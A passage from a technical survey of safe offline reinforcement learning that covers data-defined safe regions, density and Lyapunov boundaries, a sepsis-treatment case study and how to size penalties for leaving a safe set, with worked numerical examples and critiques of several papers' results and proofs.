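plus a term for errors in the starting states. With γ = 0.99 this is 19,800α, while values range from −100 to 100. To keep the error below 2, α must be about 0.0001, which is a demanding standard for a learned model. The disagreement threshold is also not the same as α. Models trained on the same records can make the same mistake, and then they agree with each other and are all wrong.

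The boundary in MOReL separates reliable predictions from unreliable ones. If the records contain many crashes, the models predict crashes well, so MOReL counts crash states as known. A designer who wants safety has to start from safe records or penalize harm separately.

Other methods respond differently to unreliable predictions. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts MOReL's hard cutoff with MOPO, an algorithm from the same year as MOReL that subtracts a penalty from the reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the simulated run when it reaches the unknown region and sets the reward to zero from then on. This deters the policy only where continuing would have earned more than zero.

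### Familiar actions can lead to unfamiliar states

Many offline methods restrict only the actions, so the policy can still reach unfamiliar states. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), for example, lowers the estimated value of actions that do not appear in the recordings. Suppose a demonstrator drove a cart at about 1 m/s and corrected its speed with accelerations between −0.2 and 0.2 m/s². A policy that always accelerates at 0.2 m/s² uses an action from the recordings, but after ten seconds the cart is moving at 3 m/s, faster than any recorded speed. The recordings contain no information about which actions are sensible at that speed.

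Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, describe the same drift in hospital treatment, where a series of ordinary doses can put a patient in a condition that the records hardly cover. In their conference slides, they attribute the problem to the training of methods like CQL, which suppresses unfamiliar actions but does not restrict the resulting states.

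Checking the density of the next state as well is not enough, because a familiar state can have only unfamiliar successors. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, therefore score an action by the lowest density the system will meet from then on if it makes the best possible choices:

$$G(s_0,a_0) = \min_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\;\max_{t\ge 0}\;\big[-\log P(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

$P$ is the density of state-action pairs in the data. Because $-\log P$ grows as the density falls, the maximum is its value at the least familiar step of a path. The minimum then selects the path whose least familiar step has the highest density.

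Suppose a robot can choose between two actions, and the density threshold is 0.03. Action A has a density of 0.20 now, but two steps later the density drops to 0.001 whatever the robot does. Action B has a density of 0.05 and leads to a path that stays at that density. A plain density rule allows both. The new rule limits $G$ to −log 0.03 ≈ 3.5. Since $G$ is 6.9 for A and 3.0 for B, the new rule allows only B.

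Kang and colleagues prove that the pairs below such a limit form a control invariant set, so the system can stay above the density threshold indefinitely. The distance rule does not guarantee this. An exact Lyapunov density model excludes the state where the corridor robot is half a metre from the stairs at 0.8 m/s, because every path from there ends in a fall, which the recordings do not contain. It also excludes the state where the fast robot is three metres away, because the robot could stop safely only by passing through speeds that nobody recorded.

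A plain density rule can lead an agent to a state where every action is rare in the data, even when the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead. Kang and colleagues construct a counterexample for every planning length $H$. An agent on a number line earns reward for moving right, and every step to the right is common in the data until position $H$. There the recorded player acted at random, so every action is rare. A planner that looks $H$ steps ahead finds no rare actions on the way right, so it takes the agent to position $H$. The Lyapunov rule sends the agent left, to a place where it can stay without taking a rare action.

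To learn $G$, the program repeatedly replaces its estimate for each recorded pair with the larger of two numbers, the pair's own $-\log P$ and the best estimate available at the next state:

$$G(s,a) \leftarrow \max\big\{-\log P(s,a),\; \gamma \min_{a'} G(s',a')\big\}$$

With γ = 1 and exact calculations, this converges to the right answer. A discount factor below 1 makes learning more manageable but understates distant drops in density. Even if everything else is exact, the guaranteed density after $t$ steps falls from $c$ to $c^{1/\gamma^t}$. For $c$ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the guaranteed density after 100 steps is about 0.000003.

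The size of the resulting set depends on how the actions in the data were chosen. Kang and colleagues simulated a system that spirals away from its centre unless a controller holds it back. When the data came from random actions, large actions were rare. Small actions can hold the system only near its centre, so it could stay in only a tiny part of the dense region. With data from a controller that steadied the system, it could stay in most of the dense region. A designer should therefore record a demonstrator who corrects disturbances, as Robey and colleagues also advise for barrier functions.

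In tests on a simulated hopping robot, a lunar lander and blood-sugar control, a planner using $G$ earned more reward than planners limited by plain density or by disagreement between models. The hopping robot fell over with a lenient threshold, hopped to the goal with a moderate one, and stood still with a strict one.

### A guarded region for sepsis treatment

Yan and colleagues combine a boundary around states and actions with explicit medical limits. They used records from the American database MIMIC-III, covering 18,923 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each step covers four hours. The state is thirteen numbers that describe the patient, and the action is a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

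Their method, Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning (OGSRL), begins by looking for the smallest region that leaves out at most a chosen share $\alpha_c$ of the recorded pairs. They describe the region with a polynomial. Let $x$ be the 15 numbers for state and action, and let $e(x)$ list all products of these numbers up to degree $d$. A pair is inside if $q(x) = e(x)^\top P\, e(x)$ is at most 1, where the matrix $P$ solves

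$$\min_P \; \log\det P^{-1} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf{1}[\,q(x_i) > 1\,] \le \alpha_c$$

The quantity $\log\det P^{-1}$ measures the size of the region. With $d = 1$ the region is an ellipsoid, and higher degrees allow it to bend. If $\alpha_c$ is 0.05 and there are 100,000 pairs, the program may leave out 5,000 of them, and it excludes those whose removal shrinks the region most. These are the unusual patients and treatments, so the region is least useful for patients with the rarest cases.

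The polynomial quickly becomes unwieldy. With 15 variables and $d$ = 3, $e(x)$ has 816 entries and $P$ has 333,336 separate numbers. For large datasets, Yan and colleagues use a kernel density estimate and search for the density below which the chosen share of recorded pairs falls. They calibrate this threshold on the same data used to build the estimate, and every recorded pair raises the density at its own position, so new pairs from the same doctors will fall below this threshold somewhat more often than the chosen share. Calibrating on held-out records would avoid this.

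They also mention a nearest-neighbour score as a substitute. The score can be the distance to the $k$-th nearest recording. With $k = 1$ this is the same as the distance rule, while a larger $k$ requires several similar recordings.

OGSRL then trains the policy in a constrained Markov decision process where each step outside the region has a cost of 1. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 0.05 limits the chance of any exit within 20 steps to about 6 percent. The limit is above 5 percent because discounting reduces the weight of the twentieth step to 0.82. It holds in the learned model, and applies to real patients only to the extent that the model is accurate.

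Intensive care records include patients who died, so they are not a collection of safe trajectories. A state can be common in the data because many patients deteriorated in the same way. OGSRL therefore adds limits from medical knowledge: blood oxygen saturation of at least 92 percent and urine output of at least 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. These limits are also budgets, so individual violations remain possible.

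### What the mortality estimate measures

The table shows the main results with and without the boundary, which Yan and colleagues call the guardian. Agreement is the share of steps where the policy's doses were close to the doctor's. CPO is the constrained learning algorithm that OGSRL uses inside the model.

| Method | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 6.32% |
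| CQL | 0.789 | 4.86% |
| CQL with guardian | 0.909 | 5.53% |
| Model-based CPO | 0.00004 | no estimate |
| Model-based CPO with guardian (OGSRL) | 0.549 | 1.38% |

OGSRL's estimated mortality is 78 percent below the clinicians' figure, and its reward is 51 percent higher. Yan and colleagues reported the same two numbers when they published the method at NeurIPS in 2025. The two CPO rows show the effect of the boundary most clearly. Adding the guardian raised the policy's agreement with doctors from almost none of the steps to more than half.

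The mortality figure is the share of simulated patients who reach a "dead" state before the simulation ends, so it excludes later deaths. The simulator finds recorded cases similar to the current patient and dose, and uses what happened to them as its prediction.

The policy also trained in a simulator of the same nearest-neighbour type. If this kind of model overestimates a treatment's benefit, that treatment will tend to look good in both training and evaluation. The evaluation simulator also used the complete dataset, including the test patients' records. A boundary reduces the first problem by keeping the policy near real cases, but a prediction based on many similar cases can still be wrong about a treatment's effect.

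This can happen because doctors choose treatments for reasons that the thirteen numbers do not capture. Suppose two patients have identical records, but one looks grey and confused, so the doctor gives that patient a vasopressor. If such patients die more often, the simulator predicts that the drug is harmful and rewards a policy for withholding it. More records of the same kind would not correct the error.

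The guardian raised the estimated mortality of CQL from 4.86 to 5.53 percent. The lower estimate is less trustworthy because CQL without the guardian often moved into states for which the simulator has little data, so the increase does not show that the guardian made treatment worse.

The 51 percent increase in reward could come mostly from patients who were only mildly ill. The reward is 1 divided by the SOFA score, a scale from 0 to 24 on which higher numbers mean more organ failure. Lowering the score from 2 to 1 adds 0.5 to the reward, while lowering it from 12 to 6 adds only 0.08. The results make OGSRL a candidate for careful testing, but only a clinical trial could show whether fewer patients die.

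### A theorem with two versions

Yan and colleagues also set out to prove that the polynomial region stays within the area the data actually cover. Let α be the share of pairs that an ideal region of this type leaves out. The theorem in the preprint bounds the probability of failure by $\exp(-2N^2(\alpha_c-\alpha))$, but the proof gives $\exp(-2N(\alpha_c-\alpha)^2)$. With $\alpha_c - \alpha$ = 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, the stated bound requires 13 recorded pairs, while the bound in the proof requires about 15,000. The paper's formula for how much data is needed uses the stated bound.

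The proof has a more serious gap. It shows that the learned region is no larger than an ideal region inside the covered area, and concludes that the learned region lies inside the ideal one. This does not follow, since a small circle can lie partly or entirely outside a larger one. The inequality in the proof also assumes independent samples, but successive records of one patient are closely related. The experiments use the kernel version, so these problems don't affect them, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover them either.

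### Choosing a learned boundary

Density-based boundaries continue to spread in medicine. In *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for MCS Weaning*, Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025) use one to decide how fast to turn down a mechanical heart pump. Their algorithm, CORMPO, uses a density model to discourage states and actions that the records hardly cover. The published version, *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, reports 28 percent more reward than other offline methods on real and synthetic data. The reward is again estimated with a learned simulator, so the same caution applies as for sepsis.

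The methods differ most in the recordings they need and in the mistakes they tend to make.

| Method | Recordings | Guarantee | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS3 | Successful runs plus failed or random ones | None | The planner finds states that the classifier scores too highly |
| MOReL | Any transitions, with a known reward | Approximate lower limit on reward, if the detector of unknown pairs is correct | All models agree on a wrong prediction |
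| Lyapunov density model | Any transitions, preferably from a steadying controller | The system can stay in familiar states, if density and dynamics are exact | The rule rejects rare but harmless states |
| OGSRL | A large archive plus medical limits | Incomplete proof for the polynomial version | The policy exploits errors in the simulator |

If the designer can easily collect failures, as in a simulator, a classifier is a good choice because it learns from the states that matter most for the boundary. If only safe recordings are available, a density rule that accounts for future states is better than one that checks only the current state. If the recordings include harmful trajectories as well as successful ones, measuring familiarity is not enough, and the designer needs a separate safety cost.

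When every record already includes such a cost, the designer may not need to define a set from the data. In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su et al. (2025) train a sequence model to stay within a given cost budget. The model met the safety constraints in 35 of 38 tasks.

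## How large the penalty for leaving must be

A boundary changes what an agent learns only if the agent is penalized for crossing it. In the earlier shortcut example, the robot left the set when the exit penalty was 10 and stayed inside when it was 20. That calculation was easy because we knew the lengths of both routes, but a designer rarely knows them in advance. Researchers have proved more general results about how large a penalty must be, but these results concern penalties for failures, such as collisions, and apply only partly to penalties for leaving the set.

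### The delay between the mistake and the failure

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) study deterministic systems and assume that every doomed state leads to failure within $H$ steps, whatever the agent does. After a failure, the agent stays in the failure state forever and is penalized with a reward of $-C$ at every step. All other rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$.

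An unsafe action leads to a doomed state or straight to failure. At best, the agent then earns $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and $-C$ from then on, which gives a discounted total of

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

A safe action leads to a recoverable state. At worst, the agent then earns $r_{\min}$ at every step for ever, a total of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is better even in this comparison if

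$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

The table gives the bound for rewards between 0 and 1. The last column converts it into a single penalty. A reward of $-C$ at every step forever has a discounted total of $-C/(1-\gamma)$, so the designer can instead apply a penalty of $C/(1-\gamma)$ once, at the failure, and end the episode there.

| Discount factor γ | Steps to failure $H$ | Per-step penalty $C$ | Equivalent single charge |
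|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.65 | 65 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 193 | 1,930 |

The penalty must be largest when a short-sighted agent faces a distant failure. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a loss 50 steps ahead counts for only 0.5 percent of its size, while the rewards on the way to it count for much more, so the penalty must be large enough to outweigh them. With γ = 0.99, the same loss still counts for 61 percent of its size.

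$H$ is a number of steps, so it depends on how often the agent acts. Suppose a robot falls three seconds after its mistake. At ten actions a second, $H$ is 30, and with γ = 0.99 the bound is 0.35. If the controller is sped up to 100 actions a second and γ stays the same, $H$ becomes 300 and the bound rises to 19.4. Also changing γ to 0.999 would keep the discount per second almost the same.

Subtracting a constant from all rewards also changes the bound. For rewards between −1 and 0, with γ = 0.99 and $H$ = 10, $C$ must exceed 1.11 instead of 0.11, and the equivalent one-time penalty rises from 10.6 to 111, because failing must be worse than receiving a reward of −1 at every step forever.

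The bound compares the best possible unsafe path with the worst possible safe one, so a smaller penalty is often enough. It also assumes deterministic dynamics. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random dynamics, but it doesn't work as written, because it divides an inequality by a quantity that is negative under their definitions. When dynamics are random, a larger penalty may not help. Suppose an action counts as safe if its chance of leading to failure is below 10 percent. Action A has a 9.9 percent chance of failing at once, and action B has a 10 percent chance of failing ten steps later. With γ = 0.99, A's expected loss is 0.099 times the failure penalty and B's is 0.090 times, so raising the penalty only strengthens the preference for B, the riskier action.

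### The bound in an algorithm

Thomas and colleagues built the penalty into an algorithm called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). It collects an episode, refits several models of the dynamics, and calculates $C$ from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. It then starts short imagined runs from recorded states and trains the policy on both real and imagined steps. The designer has to specify which states are failures but not which are doomed, because the imagined runs can reveal the doomed states if they are long enough to reach the failure.

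The tests used four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. A robot failed if it fell or, in the cheetah's case, if its head touched the ground. In the standard versions of three of these tasks, the reward includes a constant bonus for staying upright. Thomas and colleagues removed it so that the reward would not already encode safety. They set γ to 0.99 and $H$ to 10, which worked slightly better than 5.

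SMBPO's rewards were similar to or higher than those of four safe learning methods that had no model of the dynamics, and it had far fewer failures. The same model-based algorithm with $C = 0$ learned about as quickly but failed more often. With $C$ set by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer failures but slower learning.

These results support the penalty, but the safety theorem for learned models does not cover the algorithm used in the experiments. The theorem requires that the set of predictions always include the true next state and that each action be valued by the worst prediction in the set. The tested algorithm averaged over the models instead, because using the worst case was too cautious and hindered exploration.

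### When a finite penalty is enough

Massiani and colleagues charge a single penalty $p$ at the moment of failure. They also assume a deterministic system in which every doomed state leads to failure within a fixed number of steps $T$. They prove that any $p$ above the following value makes the best policy safe from every recoverable state:

$$p^\star = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[\, R_{\text{doomed}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{unsafe}}-R_{\text{safe}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min} \right]$$

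$R_{\text{doomed}}$ is the highest reward in a doomed state, $R_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the highest reward for an unsafe action, and $R_{\text{safe}}$ is the lowest reward for a safe action. $V_{\min}$ is the best safe policy's lowest value in any recoverable state.

For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and $T$ = 10, the formula gives 12.7 if $V_{\min}$ is 0. If the agent can earn a discounted total of at least 8 from every recoverable state, the formula gives 3.8. A designer who knows a decent safe policy can therefore justify a smaller penalty.

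Once the penalty exceeds $p^\star$, increasing it further doesn't change the best policy, because that policy never fails and so never incurs the penalty. Training may still take longer to find that policy with a larger penalty.

In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a shelf receives a reward of −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but a badly designed reward gives it +1 per unit of time while it is falling. The robot's planning horizon τ corresponds to a discount factor of $e^{-1/\tau}$. When both τ and the fall last 1 unit, the penalty for leaving the safe region must exceed 4.4. If the fall lasts 3 units, the penalty must exceed 39.

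With the shorter fall, reducing τ to 0.25 raises the required penalty to 27. Increasing τ to 10 instead raises it slightly, to 5.4, because the cost of crossing the shelf then counts more. If safe behaviour also incurs a cost, a longer horizon therefore lowers the required penalty only up to a point.

The reward function can matter as much as the horizon. Massiani and colleagues simulated a simplified satellite that had to stay near a target height, with γ = 0.6. When the reward was given only at the target, any positive penalty was enough. When the satellite was rewarded for being at roughly the right height, whatever its speed, it also earned reward in states from which it was bound to fail, and the penalty had to be 111. Subtracting reward for high speeds and thruster use raised the required penalty to 136, because safe states then had low values. Before increasing a penalty, a designer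 should therefore check whether the task reward function gives reward in dangerous states or subtracts reward in safe ones.

Not every system has the required limit $T$ on the time to failure. A pole tilted only slightly beyond the angle that its motor can hold falls very slowly at first, and no single $T$ covers every such starting angle. Massiani and colleagues also note that their analysis does not hold when a neural network represents the values, because changing the network's estimate for one state can change its estimates for others.

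### Tasks that allow some risk

A penalty can prevent failure entirely, but it may not be able to limit failure to a small, nonzero risk. Massiani and colleagues show this with a two-state example where γ = 0.1. The agent can stay in the safe state for a reward of 0, or move to the failure state, receive a reward of 1 and then incur the penalty $p$. The designer allows a discounted risk of 0.01.

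Let θ be the probability of choosing to fail (here θ is not the distance threshold). The discounted risk is 0.1θ, so the best permitted policy has θ = 0.1. But the penalised score is

$$0.1\,\theta\,(1 - 0.1\,p)$$

The agent does best by always failing if $p$ is below 10, and by never failing if $p$ is above 10. At exactly 10, every θ scores zero, so the agent has no reason to choose 0.1 over any other value. A designer who accepts some risk has to measure and limit it separately.

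Algorithms that reward randomness have a related problem. SAC, for example, adds a bonus for varied actions, weighted by a temperature α, and its ideal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the action's value. If there are only two actions, and the safe one is worth 5 more than the unsafe one, the policy takes the unsafe one 0.7 percent of the time at α = 1 and 27 percent of the time at α = 5. Getting back to 0.7 percent at α = 5 would require a difference of 25.

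*Viability of Future Actions* proves that no finite penalty makes such a policy completely safe. But if the penalty is above some finite threshold, the policy's most likely action in every recoverable state is safe, so a designer can train with randomness and then always use the most likely action. In the paper's simulations, a higher temperature also made this action more robust to disturbances, but it slowed the hopping robot, which in some runs learned to stand still.

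### Small chances of a large penalty

Suppose an action earns 10 with a probability of 99 percent and leads to an exit with a probability of 1 percent, while doing nothing earns 0. The expected gain from acting is

$$0.99 \times 10 - 0.01\,p$$

This is positive if $p$ is below 990. Even with an exit penalty of 100, ten times the reward of 10, the best policy takes the action every time and exits on average once in 100 tries. If the chance of an exit is 0.1 percent, the best policy takes the action whenever the penalty is below 9,990.

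The agent also has to experience the penalty to learn from it. If an action has a 1 percent chance of taking the agent out of the region, there is a 37 percent chance that the agent will not have left after 100 tries. Until it leaves, the action looks like a reliable source of reward, however large $p$ is.

Large penalties also make learning noisy. With a 1 percent chance of a penalty of 1,000 in each episode, the standard deviation is about 99 per episode, and averaging over 100 episodes leaves an error of about 10. If each step reduces the return by 1, this error can hide a ten-step difference between two routes. With a penalty of 20, the error would be only 0.2. *CSPO* (2026) also warns that large penalty weights in deep reinforcement learning can increase the variance of the updates and make policies too cautious.

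In a lane-keeping simulation from *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, 1.8 percent of episodes were safe with a low penalty and 100 percent with a high one, but the high penalty also raised the typical sideways error from 0.53 to 1.11 metres. Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, although their theorem allows any larger one.

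### When ending the episode is a reward

The effect of ending an episode when the agent leaves the set depends on the reward the agent would have received by continuing. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 per step and is 50 steps from its goal, so that continuing to the goal would add −50 to its return. If leaving the set ends the episode with no penalty, the robot maximizes its return by leaving immediately.

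After an ordinary step, the program updates its estimate towards $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state. After a termination it uses $r$ alone, so termination acts like a penalty of $\gamma V(s')$. With γ = 0.99, this is a penalty of 39.6 if $V(s')$ is 40 and a reward of 39.6 if $V(s')$ is −40. Early in training, when the estimates are often close to zero, the effect is small.

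*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that idealised agents seek termination when their rewards are negative and avoid it when their rewards are positive. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes the same tendency in programs that learn a reward from demonstrations. If the learned reward is always negative, the agent tends to end the episode as soon as possible, even if it hasn't finished the task.

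When future rewards are positive, termination can be too large a penalty. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert could stop a robot, which ended the episode. Being stopped carried no explicit penalty, but the policy still learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its success rate collapsed. The paper replaces termination with *truncation*, in which the episode still ends but the update includes $\gamma V(s')$ as if it had continued. Being stopped then carries no penalty in itself, so the designer can choose the penalty separately.

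If every step carries a penalty of 1, an emergency stop like that of Ainsworth and colleagues needs an added penalty. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) gives a rule for a different task, in which a program receives a penalty of 1 for each call to a simulator. When an episode ends without success, the program receives a further penalty equal to the number of calls it had left, plus 1.

If a robot has a limit of 100 steps and exits after 30, it has scored −30, and the rule subtracts another 71, for a total of −101. An exit after 90 steps also scores −101. The slowest successful run scores −100, so without discounting, finishing always scores higher than leaving. With a fixed penalty of 101, exiting after 30 steps would score −131 and exiting after 90 steps would score −191, so a robot that could no longer avoid an exit would do best to leave quickly.

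Software bugs can produce the same incentives. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two small test tasks in which an agent can keep moving between two states or end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. A correct program should continue in the first task and stop in the second, so a program biased towards either choice will fail one of the tests.

### Learning the penalty during training

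Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that works when actions have random effects. Their tasks have no discounting and always end, either at a safe goal or in an unsafe state. The agent receives the *Minmax penalty* as its reward on entering an unsafe state:

$$\bar R = \min\left\{ r_{\min},\; (r_{\min}-r_{\max})\,\frac{D}{K} \right\}$$

$D$ is the *diameter*, the longest expected time to reach an ending from any state under any policy that is sure to reach one. $K$ is the *controllability*, the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of a safe ending. For rewards between −1 and 0, the penalty is 80 when $D$ is 80 steps and $K$ is 1. If $K$ is only 0.1, the penalty rises to 800.

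Taken literally, the definition makes $K$ zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, so it makes sense only for policies that differ in safety. With that restriction, the paper's theorem shows that any reward below $\bar R$ in unsafe states makes the best policy as safe as possible.

The Minmax penalty formula is best understood as a cautious choice. A smaller penalty can still leave the best policy safe, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that it never does. Suppose the safe goal is one step away, for a reward of −1, and the robot could also reach it by a ten-step detour. The detour raises the diameter, and therefore the Minmax penalty, to 10, but a penalty of 2 would be enough to make the robot go straight to the goal.

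Nobody knows $D$ and $K$ in a realistic task, so the algorithm estimates the penalty from the agent's own value estimates. It uses the difference between the highest and lowest values seen so far. If they are 10 and −40, entering an unsafe state gives a reward of −50. Each failure can lower the lowest value and so raise the next penalty. The penalty never falls, even if one of the estimates used to set it was wrong.

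In a grid world with lava, where a random action replaced the chosen one a quarter of the time, small fixed penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. It grew as the actions became more random, but the failure rate also rose because the agent started next to the lava.

In the main test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and any collision ended the episode. The baselines were the standard learning algorithm TRPO and two constrained methods with a cost limit of zero. All three collected high rewards over short episodes that often ended in a collision. TRPO with the learned penalty failed far less often but earned less reward.

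Plain TRPO lost only 1 point for a collision but earned reward continuously as it moved towards the goal. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using a larger penalty, rather than from this way of estimating it. The method also treats all unsafe states as equally bad and applies only when reaching one ends the episode.

### Penalties that adjust to a budget

Lagrangian methods raise the penalty when the measured cost is over budget and lower it when the cost is under budget:

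$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{measured cost} - d)\}$$

Here λ is the penalty per unit of cost, $d$ is the budget, and η is the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.1 and $d$ = 5 exits per episode, λ rises by 2 if the policy exits 25 times. The policy takes time to respond, so λ can rise too far and make the policy over-cautious before falling again.

Much recent work tries to reduce these swings. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed policy, the ideal multiplier jumps between its lowest and highest values as the cost crosses the budget. The paper adds a quadratic term so that the multiplier rises gradually. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses an engineering controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. This reduced the swings in simulation.

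A single λ applies the same penalty weight in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to give each state its own multiplier, and describes two ways such networks go wrong. They can spread a high penalty to safe states next to a hazard, and they can lose the learned penalty for a hazard once the policy stops visiting it.

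*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the penalty for a different reason. Its algorithm, CAP, plans with a learned model and adds a penalty to the predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain. If the penalty is at least as large as the error the model could cause in that prediction, a policy that stays within the cost limit in the model also does so in reality. Penalties that guarantee this are often too large to be useful, so CAP raises or lowers them according to the real cost of each episode.

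In 100 random grid worlds, CAP never broke the cost limit during training, while every fixed penalty that Ma and colleagues tried led to violations. On a simulated running robot with a speed limit, CAP broke the limit in an average of 1.7 of 100 training episodes. A standard Lagrangian method reached about the same reward after 1,000 episodes, 108 of which broke the limit. In a car-racing task with camera images and no skidding allowed, 93 of CAP's 200 training episodes included a skid. CAP had to learn from skids when the car would skid, so even a well-adjusted penalty could not prevent violations at the start.

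### Charging for exits instead of failures

The theorems also apply to a data-defined set if the designer treats every state outside it as a failure. A large enough exit penalty then keeps the best policy inside the set from every state where staying inside forever is possible. The relevant delay is the time until the exit, which is often shorter than the time until a crash, so a smaller penalty may be enough. For this reason, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earlier of two linked bad events.

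This guarantee is much weaker than the original. The braking cart at 8.2 metres and 1.7 m/s leaves its set even under full braking, so every policy starting there incurs the penalty. Discounting reduces the penalty for later exits, so a late exit scores better than an early one, though it may not be the safest choice. Failures inside the set, such as hitting a pillar that the set wrongly includes, incur no penalty.

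Many exits are also harmless. Once the exit penalty is large enough, the best policy is the best one that stays inside the set, and raising the penalty further doesn't change it. But if the set excludes a safe shortcut, that policy is worse than the best safe policy. The shortcut in the earlier example saves 15 steps, so with any exit penalty above 15, the best policy avoids it even if the shortcut is safe.

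A sensible penalty for leaving the region is the expected harm. If a failure is as bad as 1,000 extra steps and one exit in 50 leads to a failure, the penalty should be 20 steps, and the robot should not take the shortcut. If only one exit in 500 leads to a failure, the penalty is 2 steps and the shortcut is worth taking. Safe recordings don't show how often exits lead to failure, so the designer has to estimate this rate in a simulator or guess. The rate also varies along the boundary, so a penalty based on the average is too low at the staircase and too high in an empty corridor.

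The form of the penalty matters as well as its size. The table compares four forms for a robot that spends five steps outside, at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 metres beyond the boundary, and then returns.

| Form of exit penalty | Total charge | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off, 20 per crossing | 20 | The price of an exit is easy to interpret | A robot already outside has no reason to return |
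| Per step, 20 per step outside | 100 | The robot has a reason to return quickly | Crashing can become cheaper than returning |
| Distance-graded, 50 per metre per step | 45 | Small and large departures have different prices | The result depends on the units and the shape of the curve |
| Termination | The future reward lost | The robot collects nothing outside | Exits become attractive if future rewards are negative |

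If the penalty for leaving the set applies at every step outside it, the failure penalty must exceed the highest total penalty for returning. Suppose a robot is 30 steps outside the set and receives a penalty of 5 for each step, in addition to the usual 1. The total penalty for returning is 180. If a crash ends the episode with a penalty of 100, crashing gives the robot a smaller total penalty than returning.

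When the penalty grows with distance past the boundary, whether the robot stays inside depends on the shape of the penalty curve. Suppose going $z$ metres past the boundary earns an extra reward of $z$. A quadratic penalty of $kz^2$ is almost zero near the boundary, so the robot does best by going $1/(2k)$ metres past it. That distance is 5 centimetres for $k$ = 10 and half a millimetre for $k$ = 1,000, and no finite $k$ reduces it to zero. A linear penalty of $kz$ keeps the robot inside if $k$ is above 1. *CSPO* describes the same difference for penalties on expected cost. Smooth penalties typically enforce a constraint exactly only as their weight goes to infinity, while some penalties with a sharp corner can do so at a finite weight.

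Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, penalise a robot arm once it comes within a chosen distance of an obstacle. The penalty grows roughly as 1 divided by the remaining distance, so moving from 10 centimetres to 1 centimetre away raises the penalty several times over. A separate term in the training objective pulls the arm towards its nearest neighbours in a set of safe positions generated by a motion planner instead of taken from recordings. The arm collided less often than with the baseline methods, but Haque and colleagues state that the penalties give no formal guarantee.

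### A procedure for choosing the penalty

The following steps suit training in a simulator, where exits and failures do no damage. The numbers are for a robot that receives a reward of −1 per step, acts ten times a second and fails at most three seconds after its mistake.

1. Charge failures and exits separately if the simulator can detect failures. The exit penalty then only has to cover the extra caution that the designer wants near the boundary.
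2. Choose γ so that a failure still counts when the mistake happens. Here $H$ is 30, and keeping $\gamma^H$ above one half requires γ of at least 0.977.
3. Calculate the failure penalty from the bound of Thomas and colleagues. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 0, the single charge is 135. Raise it if returning from outside the set could cost more than that.
4. Start the exit penalty at the expected harm of an exit. If 10 percent of exits in the simulator lead to a failure, that is 13.5.
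5. Allow for chance. To deter an action that gains $g$ and causes an exit with probability $q$, the penalty must exceed $g(1-q)/q$. Deterring a 1 percent risk for a gain of 2 takes a penalty of 198. If that is too high for stable learning, use a separate limit on the number of exits.
6. If an exit ends the episode, also charge for the remaining steps. Otherwise, use truncation or let the episode continue.
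7. Train with several penalties, each about three times the last, and repeat each run with different random seeds. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried values from 0.3 to 1,000 in this way. It set an upper limit at the largest value that kept at least 75 percent of the unpenalised reward, which was between 1 and 30 depending on the task. Below that limit, it chose the value with the fewest violations among those that did not clearly reduce the reward.
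8. Watch how episodes end. If the robot leaves early and scores well, ending the episode is too cheap. If it stands still, the exit penalty may be too high. If it fails without leaving the set first, change the boundary instead of the penalty.

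## Blocking exits instead of penalising them

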